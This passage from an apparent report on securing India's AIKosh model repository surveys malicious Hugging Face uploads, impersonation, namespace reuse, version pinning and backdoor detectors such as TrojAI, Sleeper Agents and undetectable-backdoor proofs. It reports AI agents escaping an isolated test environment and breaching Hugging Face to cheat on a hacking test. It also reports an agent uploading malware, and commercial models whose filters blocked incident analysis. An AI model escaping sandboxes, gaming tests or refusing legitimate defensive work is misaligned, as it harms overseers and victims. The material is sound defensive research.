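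All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or something similar, meaning that somebody had removed the original developer's restrictions on what the model will say. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, counts more than 6,500 models with such labels on Hugging Face in July. People who want one usually have to get it from a stranger, which helps attackers. A government repository would probably reject such models for reasons unrelated to malicious code, and so would avoid attacks that rely on this label.

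Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog caught an AI agent uploading malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account published a fake version of Meta's Llama language models. The fake version's files stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded them. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the code on the machine where it was made and sent its own keys and database password to a public page.

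JFrog concluded from the leaked data that the uploads came from ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out attacks, but could not identify the person directing it. Five hours after the first upload, the same account published another malicious model under a new name, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

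Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default refuses pickles that try to do more than load weights. This default would have blocked the malicious pickles in the first fake model, but it would not have helped a user who agreed to run the scripts that came with the model. A government office that still runs an older version would not have had the protection against pickles either.

The agent was clumsy, but it made and uploaded a second attempt within an afternoon. Low-effort, automated attempts are a serious problem for a hub where anyone can open an account. AIKosh's registration checks would have hindered this agent much more than any scanner, because it would have needed a registered organisation and a government login.

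Some attackers use model repositories to spread malware without uploading a model. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported that attackers had set up 3,501 Spaces, the pages on which Hugging Face users host small applications, to promote fake game cheats. At least one of the advertised installers stole data from Windows machines. A scanner that examines only model files would miss these pages.

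### Why most alarms are false

Düzgün's five repositories were among the 226,310 in the GGUF format that Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. When malicious files are this rare, even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms.

If a scanner caught all five malicious repositories and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the 226,305 clean ones, it would raise about 226 false alarms along with the five real ones. A reviewer would have to check about 46 alarms for each malicious repository, and might stop looking carefully after the first few dozen.

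The result depends heavily on how often the scanner is wrong about clean files:

| Clean repositories wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,263 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 226 | 5 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 | 5 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 5 | 69% |

This helps explain why JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, and why a large hub might show users warnings and leave the decision to them instead of blocking every flagged file.

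The example assumes a better scanner than the antivirus and pickle scanners on Hugging Face, which caught none of the five malicious repositories. It also assumes that there were only five. The true number may be higher, because Düzgün's method could detect only certain kinds of tampering and Hugging Face had already removed the AI agent's uploads. But even if there were 50, and a scanner caught them all and wrongly flagged one clean repository in 1,000, only 18% of its alarms would be real.

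Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, the number of models grew by 44% in ten months, and at a constant error rate, false alarms would have increased too.

A small repository has far fewer false alarms to check. AIKosh had 329 models in August 2026, so a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in 1,000 would probably raise no false alarms. Even a very strict scanner that wrongly flags one in 20 would raise only about 16, which a specialist could examine in a few weeks. AIKosh also receives 35 to 40 datasets a day, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a month.

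AIKosh could therefore hold back anything that can run code, whatever its apparent purpose, until a person has reviewed it. This policy would be unworkable on Hugging Face. If AIKosh has the same share of such models as Protect AI found in 2025, reviewers would have to examine about a dozen of the models it already has.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A scanner can't protect a host from a file that attacks the machine processing it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems in this way, starting with a malicious dataset (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

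Hugging Face processes datasets automatically on machines called workers. The intruder's dataset exploited two flaws in the workers' software. The attack did not require a user to download anything or an employee to make a mistake that day. One flaw let the dataset read other files on the worker, including passwords and the worker's own source code. The other, in the handling of templates in the dataset's configuration, let the intruder run any code. The company described both flaws more fully on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), a security specialist, quoted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

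The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and internal systems, and moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. It got results out by writing them to datasets on Hugging Face's own service, which it could read from outside.

AI agents carried out the intrusion from 9 to 13 July without a person directing each step. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. Most failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents could replace a failed approach very quickly. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability and had inferred that it might store the answers. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing internally. In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identified an unreleased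 research model as the main one responsible.

The damage appears to have been limited. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and checked that its published software was clean.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such conclusions "bounded findings" because the absence of a tampered package doesn't prove that the intruder was unable to tamper with one. The trackr.live article adds that much of the early account relied on Hugging Face's own testimony. Both cautions are justified, but the finding of no tampering is plausible, because the agents wanted test answers and had no use for altered models. An intruder who did want to alter models would have had good reason to start with the same flaws.

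Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It reported the incident to the police and brought in outside investigators. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which is sensible because the attack had spread over a weekend.

During its investigation, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the intruder's commands, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. It recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need one. This advice is especially relevant to government hosts, which may not be allowed to send records of an attack to a foreign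 company.

### Isolating the machines that open uploads

Any host that does more than store files is exposed to the same kind of attack. AIKosh opens tables to calculate statistics and produce previews, accepts zip archives, and imports datasets from other sites. The software that reads a table or sound recording can have flaws, even though these files seem safer than pickles, and the July intrusion began with a dataset. Malware scanners also have to open files, as do staff who want to inspect them before approval.

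The usual countermeasure is to open each upload in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that the host can create in moments. The host copies one upload onto it, processes the file, takes back the result and deletes the machine. The machine holds no passwords or anything else worth stealing, can't connect to the internet or the host's internal network, and shuts down if the job takes too long. Malicious code may still run there, but it can do little damage.

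Some of AIKosh's routes need more than one such machine. With the pull interface, AIKosh fetches a file from an address the contributor supplies, so the machine fetching it needs an internet connection. That machine should pass the file unopened to another machine that has no connection. The host should also keep published files where none of these machines can change them, so that an attacker who took over one of them could not alter the models others download.

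Malicious code that takes control of the machine can also write anything into the output, including a falsely high quality score or a preview that attacks the next program to open it. The host should accept only output in the expected form, such as a number between 0 and 100 or a picture of a certain size.

Isolation can fail. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents that attacked it started in an isolated test environment and escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service they needed to install software, one of the few connections they were allowed. A host should therefore allow as few such connections as possible and have someone watch for any machine that tries to do something it has no reason to do.

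Isolation also protects the host far better than it protects users. A malicious model may do nothing suspicious on an isolated machine, because the attacker may have written the code for a different kind of computer or, as with the GGUF models in November, left the last step to the user. The host then publishes the model in good faith. A careful user would also open a new model in isolation, without passwords or a network connection, especially if it comes with scripts. AIKosh's online notebooks could offer that protection to people who don't know how to set it up, if the platform also isolates each user's notebook from the others.

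## Impersonated publishers and links that change after approval

A downloader also needs to know that a model comes from the publisher named on its page. On Hugging Face, she can check the account name, the verified badge that some accounts have, the download count, and the model card (the publisher's own description of the model), but none of these is reliable on its own.

### Names and badges

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines the account's name and the model's name. Account names are unique, but anyone can register an unused one, even if it resembles the name of a well-known company. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes fake organisation accounts that used lookalike names to exploit a real company's reputation. The model's name is even weaker evidence of who published it, because publishers can call their models whatever they like.

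An organisation earns the verified badge by proving that it controls a particular web domain. The badge is useful, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face, about 3%, were verified. A missing badge was therefore almost no evidence of impersonation, since most genuine organisations didn't have one either. The share may have risen since then. Even when an organisation has a badge, users have to know which web domain belongs to the real publisher.

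*Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also studies look-alike names on Hugging Face. Many similar names are innocent, because people who fine-tune a model often name the result after the original. A program can still list similar names for staff to check. *TypoSmart* (2025) describes one that compares names in six software registries and helped remove 3,658 look-alike packages in a month.

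### The false privacy filter

In May 2026, Hugging Face removed a fake OpenAI release that had misled people with its name, model card and download count. After OpenAI published a model called Privacy Filter, an account called Open-OSS published "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" with a model card copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. The copied card kept the link to OpenAI's documentation, so a user who followed it would have found a genuine document.

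HiddenLayer found that the fake card differed from the original in one important way, telling users to download the whole repository and run a script. On a Windows computer, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the script failed without showing an error. It got its instructions from another website, so the attacker could change what it did without editing anything on Hugging Face.

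The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. In under 18 hours it received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The download count was more than four times what AIKosh had recorded for all its artefacts in almost a year and a half.

HiddenLayer concluded that the repository's download and like counts were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, but someone who can run hundreds of fake accounts can also download a file many times. Some real people probably found the repository because the fake activity had pushed it up the list, but nobody knows how many of them ran the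 script.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another publisher, which had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on 24 April. The repositories had names borrowed from popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The attacker had therefore probably been active for about two weeks before HiddenLayer found the privacy filter on 7 May. HiddenLayer reported the filter to Hugging Face, which confirmed that it broke the site's terms and removed it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

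### Imitation Qwen2 models

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported a campaign of 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2 (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The repositories drew more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for a single repository, compared with 108 for the fake Qwen2 that halaali198 had found in March.

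That repository contained no model. If a user allowed its scripts to run, the scripts installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker on the user's machine. The publisher's account, MENXIANGYU, has no obvious connection with Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Users who looked only at the second half of the repository's name would have missed this.

Pluto Security warned that a download does not always mean an infection, but it had other evidence of victims. It saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

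The campaign continued after Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the first group of accounts in response to complaints. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared. At the end of October, a copy of the most popular fake was still online under another account.

### Deleted names that anyone could take

A downloader can also check a model thoroughly, write its correct name into her software and still receive a different model a year later. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explained how this could happen. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

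Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its full name, which includes the account name. When a user or organisation deleted its account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. A stranger could register it, upload a new model under the old model's name, and wait for other people's programs to fetch it.

If the original owner deleted the account, programs that use its models would stop working for a while, and somebody might investigate. If the owner has instead moved a model to another account, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. But if the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection ends and users get the stranger's model. SC Media pointed out that users may be less suspicious in this case because the service never goes down.

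Saraf and Balassiano tested the idea on two large cloud services with model catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues included models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. Google had marked some of these models as verified, meaning it had confirmed that they would run on its service.

The researchers registered an abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing remote-access code. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the machines running them. On Google's service, they reached an isolated environment with limited permissions. On Microsoft's, they got the deployed model's permissions, which gave them a foothold in a customer's cloud account. They then removed the code.

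They also found vulnerable listings on Kaggle, which Google owns, and thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. All of this was a demonstration, and the article reports no criminal use of the method.

Google responded by scanning its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano had also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix at either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk "still exists". Google's scan doesn't protect someone whose own program downloads the model directly from Hugging Face.

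Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software security company Sonatype, told Hackread that the problem was "essentially repo-jacking by another name" (*Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*). Repo-jacking is already familiar from ordinary software, and some software registries prevent it by putting a placeholder under a retired name so nobody else can use it.

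### What AIKosh approves when it approves a link

Judging by its user manual, AIKosh may have a similar weakness, though nobody is known to have tested it. When a contributor imports a model from Hugging Face, AIKosh fetches the "metadata and redirection link" (the model's description and address).

For GitHub projects, AIKosh takes "the latest main branch version by default", which is usually the owner's current version. The manual is unclear about whether AIKosh fetches and stores this version once, when the contributor adds the project, or fetches it again for each download. If it fetches the files for each download, users get the owner's latest version, even if no reviewer has seen it.

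The manual is sometimes imprecise, so its wording can't settle the question. For instance, its example of a Hugging Face model name is the name of a dataset about AI job salaries, apparently left over from the Kaggle instructions.

Suppose the university in Pune keeps its Marathi speech model on Hugging Face and imports it to AIKosh from there. In March, the head of the lab and AIKosh's staff approve the model's description and address, and perhaps also the files at that address at the time. In June, the lab replaces the weights with better ones. In September, somebody steals the engineer's password and replaces them again. A year later, the university merges its accounts and deletes the old one, and a stranger registers the deleted account's name. AIKosh's page could look the same throughout, with the university's name and a government web address.

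Most changes will be welcome to users, like the one in June, but AIKosh can't identify the bad ones unless it detects changes.

Models that stay on a contributor's own server raise the same question, since users get whatever the server supplies at that moment.

Links also weaken AIKosh's protection against impersonation. A criminal would find it hard to register on AIKosh as OpenAI, because the platform asks for official documents. But a university engineer could import the fake privacy filter from Open-OSS by mistake, instead of the real one from OpenAI. The fake would then appear on AIKosh with the university named as the contributor. The engineer would also write the title that users see. The manual forbids special characters in titles, which presumably rules out the slash in a full Hugging Face name, so users may have to follow the link to learn which account published the model.

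### Pinning a version or keeping a copy

The simplest protection is to link to one exact version, which developers call pinning. Hugging Face and GitHub keep a history of each repository and identify every saved version by a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the contents. If the files change later, a link that includes the hash still leads to the old ones. If a stranger takes over the name, the new repository won't contain a version with that hash, so the user gets an error instead of a malicious model.

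Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, and they advise organisations with sensitive systems to go further by checking a model and then keeping their own copy. The two methods protect against different events:

| After approval | Link by name | Pinned link | Host's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner updates the model | Users get the update | Users get the approved version | Users get the approved version |
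| An attacker takes over the account and replaces the files | Users get the attacker's files | Users get the approved version, unless the attacker deletes it | Users get the approved version |
| The owner deletes the model | The download fails | The download fails | Users get the approved version |
| A stranger registers the deleted name | Users get the stranger's files | The download fails | Users get the approved version |

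Neither method helps if the approved version was already bad, and both would preserve it. They also can't control what a script fetches from elsewhere when it runs, as the false privacy filter's script did. Reviewers should reject scripts that download further code, or ask the contributor to include that code in the repository.

AIKosh is small enough to store a copy of every model it lists. Even if its 329 models averaged 50 gigabytes each, the copies would take up about 16 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Some licences may not allow AIKosh to redistribute a model, and in those cases it could use a pinned link.

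Copies would also make a national repository less dependent on Hugging Face, a single foreign company that may soon have a new owner. Nvidia still aims to complete its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

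The main drawback of pinning a version is that users no longer get improvements, including security fixes, automatically. Someone at AIKosh would have to review each new version before moving the link or replacing the copy. That seems manageable for models, since so few arrive and the reviewer could concentrate on the files that had changed.

Datasets are harder because some are supposed to change. AIKosh lets contributors label a dataset as updated daily or in real time, and reviewers can't check future entries, such as tomorrow's rainfall figures, when they approve it. AIKosh could instead approve the source of such a dataset, check each batch automatically as it arrives, and keep dated copies so that developers can say exactly which data they used.

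AIKosh could also follow Google's example and check all its outside links every day. A program could look for accounts that have disappeared, models that now redirect to a different owner and files whose hashes have changed, then hide the affected pages until someone has reviewed them.

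## Backdoors in model weights and the tests that look for them

A pinned link or a stored copy guarantees that users get the model the reviewers approved, even if that model contains a backdoor. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model itself. The best tests are now fairly good at finding simple backdoors in small models. They are much less reliable on large models and on backdoors unlike those the test designers had in mind.

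### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model gives the same answer as an ordinary version of the model on nearly every ordinary input. But if someone adds the trigger to an input, the backdoored model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance, whatever the rest of the input contains. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which this works.

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy by running it on ordinary examples and counting the correct answers. If no example contains the trigger, *f* and *g* get the same score. The university in Pune could test its Marathi speech model on ten thousand recordings, find that it transcribes them well, and still not know what the model would write if a particular sound played in the background.

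More testing of the same kind hardly helps, because there are too many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10²² five-token phrases. A tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 700,000 years to try them all.

### From road signs to language models

In *BadNets* (2017), the first well-known backdoor paper, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built image classifiers that did well on test data but misread a road sign when a simple visual mark appeared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoor could also survive retraining for a new task. A developer who fine-tunes a model from a public repository may therefore inherit a backdoor.

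*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that language models can also contain backdoors. The models in the study were helpful until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then wrote insecure code or hostile replies. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Training on deliberately difficult prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

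Since then, researchers have built backdoors that respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and an AI agent that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is supervising it. These are all laboratory demonstrations. Reese and colleagues also report that teams that ran detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, but warn that this does not guarantee safety. A detector can find only the kinds of backdoor it is able to recognise.

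### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. TrojAI is named after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. The programme began in 2020, and the final report by Reese and colleagues is dated January 2026.

TrojAI assumed that someone has received a finished model from outside and knows little about how its makers trained it, which is also true of a public host.

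The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, and its partners built thousands of models for a detection contest and planted backdoors in about half. In each round, they published some of the models, labeled to show which had backdoors, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models using machines with no network connection. For many rounds, NIST also held a further set of models in reserve to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test through repeated attempts.

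In total, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the contest:

| Kind of model | Number built |
|---|---|
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as judging the tone of a review | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 |
| Models that learn by trial and error, for example in simple games | 1,912 |
| Models that locate objects in pictures | 918 |
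| Large language models | 194 |

Only 1% of the models were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. None were speech models, so the programme has no direct evidence about the one from Pune.

TrojAI came to score detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 ranks 8 pairs in 100 in the wrong order.

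The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change. It requires a collection of models similar to the suspect, each labeled as clean or backdoored. A program calculates figures for every layer of every model, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and the spread of the weights. A second program learns which combinations of these figures tend to go with a backdoor, then uses them to give a new model a suspicion score.

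A simpler version works directly on the weights. It puts them in a fixed order, multiplies each one by a coefficient learned from the labelled models, and adds the results and a constant to get a total *s*. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) converts *s* to a probability. On one set of models that locate objects in pictures, this detector had an AUC of 0.96. On a later set with more varied designs and training data, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

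The arbitrary order of the weights adds to the difficulty. Two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their internal units arranged differently, so the coefficient meant for one unit ends up multiplying another. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them reduces this problem, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits.

Weight analysis is usually fast because it doesn't run the suspect model. One method based on summary statistics checked a whole test set of malware-detection models in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. It took 34 hours on the object-detection models and reached an AUC of only 0.75.

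The method gets worse as models get bigger. A large network has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that look like normal variation. An attacker who knows which figures the detector uses can also try to keep those figures normal. The detector returns only a score, so if AIKosh rejected the Marathi model for scoring 0.8, it could not tell the university what was wrong with the model.

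If the host of a fine-tuned model has the original, it can subtract the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's and examine only what has changed. Reese and colleagues found that this made backdoors significantly easier to detect. AIKosh's staff would have to ask contributors which model they fine-tuned. The subtraction can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

### Trigger inversion

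Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. If the suspect model classifies road signs, for example, a program takes some ordinary pictures of signs, chooses a possible answer, such as "speed limit", and looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for every picture.

The search isn't blind. From the model's weights, the program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer. It adjusts the pixels in the most promising direction, calculates again, and repeats this many times. Mathematically, it looks for the change *δ* that minimises

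average of *L*(*g*(*x* + *δ*), *t*) + *λ* × size of *δ*

where the average is over the ordinary pictures *x*, *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the chosen answer *t*, and *λ* controls how strongly the search prefers small changes. The program then tries other possible answers. If one of them needs a much smaller change than the rest, somebody may have trained the model to react to it.

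This method requires the ability to run the model, a lot of computing time, and usually some clean inputs. In principle, it doesn't require a collection of backdoored models, although many of the TrojAI teams used one to tune their detectors. The method produces a candidate trigger, which is much better evidence than a score because a reviewer can add it to fresh inputs to see whether it works.

A reconstructed trigger can still be hard for people to recognise. In a 2024 competition, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image model, and entrants used their tools to produce pictures of the triggers. A hundred people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. With the second-placed entry's pictures, 92% of people recognised one trigger but only 3% recognised another, which is worse than guessing.

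In TrojAI, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. A team led by Purdue University achieved AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds of image and language tasks. Another team using the same general approach had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.95, so results depend heavily on how well a team builds its detector.

Computing time varied even more. In one round, detectors had ten minutes for each object-locating model, but several existing programs needed about 50 hours. The Purdue team's program took a few hundred seconds, largely because it dropped unpromising candidates early. A wider search can find more triggers, but it takes longer. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a search for accidental backdoors in models that analyse computer code. As that search became more thorough, its running time rose substantially while the results levelled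 off.

Backdoor triggers are harder to search for in text than in pictures, because a program can't gradually change one word into another the way it can gradually brighten a pixel. One solution is to treat the unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, adjust the proportions, and see which words end up with the largest shares. PICCOLO, a detector that uses this method, had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 smaller language models.

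Trigger inversion generally assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. It can miss triggers that vary, depend on the meaning of a sentence, or resemble ordinary data. Researchers in the programme also developed a way to train backdoored models that evaded this kind of search.

### Unfamiliar models and false alarms

A detector that does well in a contest may do poorly on models of another kind. NIST tested this by running detectors from three rounds of image classification on models from each of the other rounds. Although all the models did the same general job, the best detectors from the August 2020 round did poorly on models from February 2021.

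Some teams improved. By February 2021, one team's detectors did well on the newest models and on those from August 2020, and passably on the round in between. Another leading team's detectors still did well only on the newest models.

Even a large test covers very few of the possible models. NIST's analysts estimated that the settings they could control in the February 2021 round, such as trigger size and training method, allowed for about 900 million different models, of which they had tested around 300.

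The detectors also repeatedly flagged the same clean models as backdoored. In nine of the twelve rounds that the testers examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half the teams. When several independently built detectors wrongly flag the same model, the model itself is probably unusual in some way.

Reese and colleagues call these oddities "natural" trojans. They arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from data that no one has tampered with. For instance, if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to identify cows by the grass. Someone who notices the shortcut can exploit it much as they would a planted trigger.

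Natural trojans appear to be weaker than planted ones. In one image round, the testers searched clean models for small patches that behaved like the planted triggers. None of these patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

For a public host, the distinction between a natural trojan and a planted backdoor matters most when it talks to the contributor. A natural trojan is a good reason to warn users or ask for a better model, but it isn't evidence of sabotage, and a detector can't reliably tell it from a planted backdoor.

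### Results for large language models

In the TrojAI round on large language models that began in April 2024, the top four teams all had a perfect AUC of 1.00. But the test included only 12 models, and every backdoor used one fixed phrase as its trigger and another as its output.

The Purdue team's detector for this round, BAIT, searches for the attacker's fixed output rather than the trigger. An image classifier has a limited list of answers, so a program can search for a trigger for each one, but a language model can write almost anything, which makes that search impractical. A model trained to produce one particular sentence assigns unusually high probability to each next word once the sentence has begun. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, follows the most likely continuations over many ordinary prompts, and flags the model if their probabilities are suspiciously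 high. Across 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods adapted to the task.

The testers then tried the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A similar test on smaller question-answering models made much less difference, typically lowering the AUC by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts.

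This helps explain why Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about language models despite the perfect scores. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Microsoft has since built a scanner for language models whose weights are public. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text and looks for recurring fragments. It ranks these as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and its attention (how much it draws on each word when producing the next one). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.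 The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored models concentrate their attention on the trigger words, but only when those words are in the input. A scanner therefore needs candidate triggers to try before attention is a useful clue.

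The newest work tries to find backdoors without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a rule that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of a fine-tuned model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method needs no labelled collection of backdoored models, so it would suit a small host. However, Khilar tested it on only two small language models, and it failed when the attacker had trained the model to resist it.

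Another recent scanner has the opposite problem of raising false alarms. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), it correctly identified all three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious". At that rate, a host that used it would have to investigate every model it received.

Other researchers monitor the model while it is running. They use a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a backdoor is active. For the TrojAI report, researchers built probes for backdoors in 40 language models. They subtracted the average internal activity when the backdoor was inactive from the average when it was active, then measured new activity along the direction of that difference. The typical probe had an AUC of 0.993 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the average was only 0.865 for one method of training the backdoor.

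The researchers had to know the trigger to build these probes, and a host doesn't know it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments on sleeper-agent models in which other probes, built from general contrasts without any information about the trigger, had AUCs above 0.99. But a probe can detect a backdoor only once someone has triggered it, so probes are more useful to a ministry that runs the model every day than to a repository that checks it once before publication.

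### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better engineering may not be enough to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no test can detect certain backdoors in a realistic amount of time.

One of their proofs applies to testers who can run a model but can't look inside it. It relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the secret key. The attacker alters the model so that it behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor. The method works for any model, but the proof doesn't apply to testers who can examine the weights, as a public host can.

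The other proof covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to some models trained by the random features method, where the developer picks part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but hide a backdoor. This works even if the attacker has to use an approved training program and approved data. Publishing the program and the data would therefore not rule out tampering unless somebody also checked where the random numbers came from.

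Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Some detectors may still be useful. The proof for testers with full access covers particular training methods, which developers don't use to build today's large language models. It also doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors that testers had planted by simpler means, such as altering the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

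The proof means that no host can truthfully claim its test would find every possible backdoor, however much it spends.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One reply to the theorem is that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. If a treatment destroys backdoors and does little harm to clean models, the defender can apply it to every model. Goldwasser and three colleagues took up this idea in a 2025 paper subtitled "Backdoor removal without detection".

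One such treatment, called selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels to erase both its normal function and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on its original task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. This requires some trustworthy data but no knowledge of the trigger. Other treatments leave the model unchanged and blur or otherwise alter each input, in the hope of disrupting any trigger it contains.

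TrojAI scored these treatments with a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

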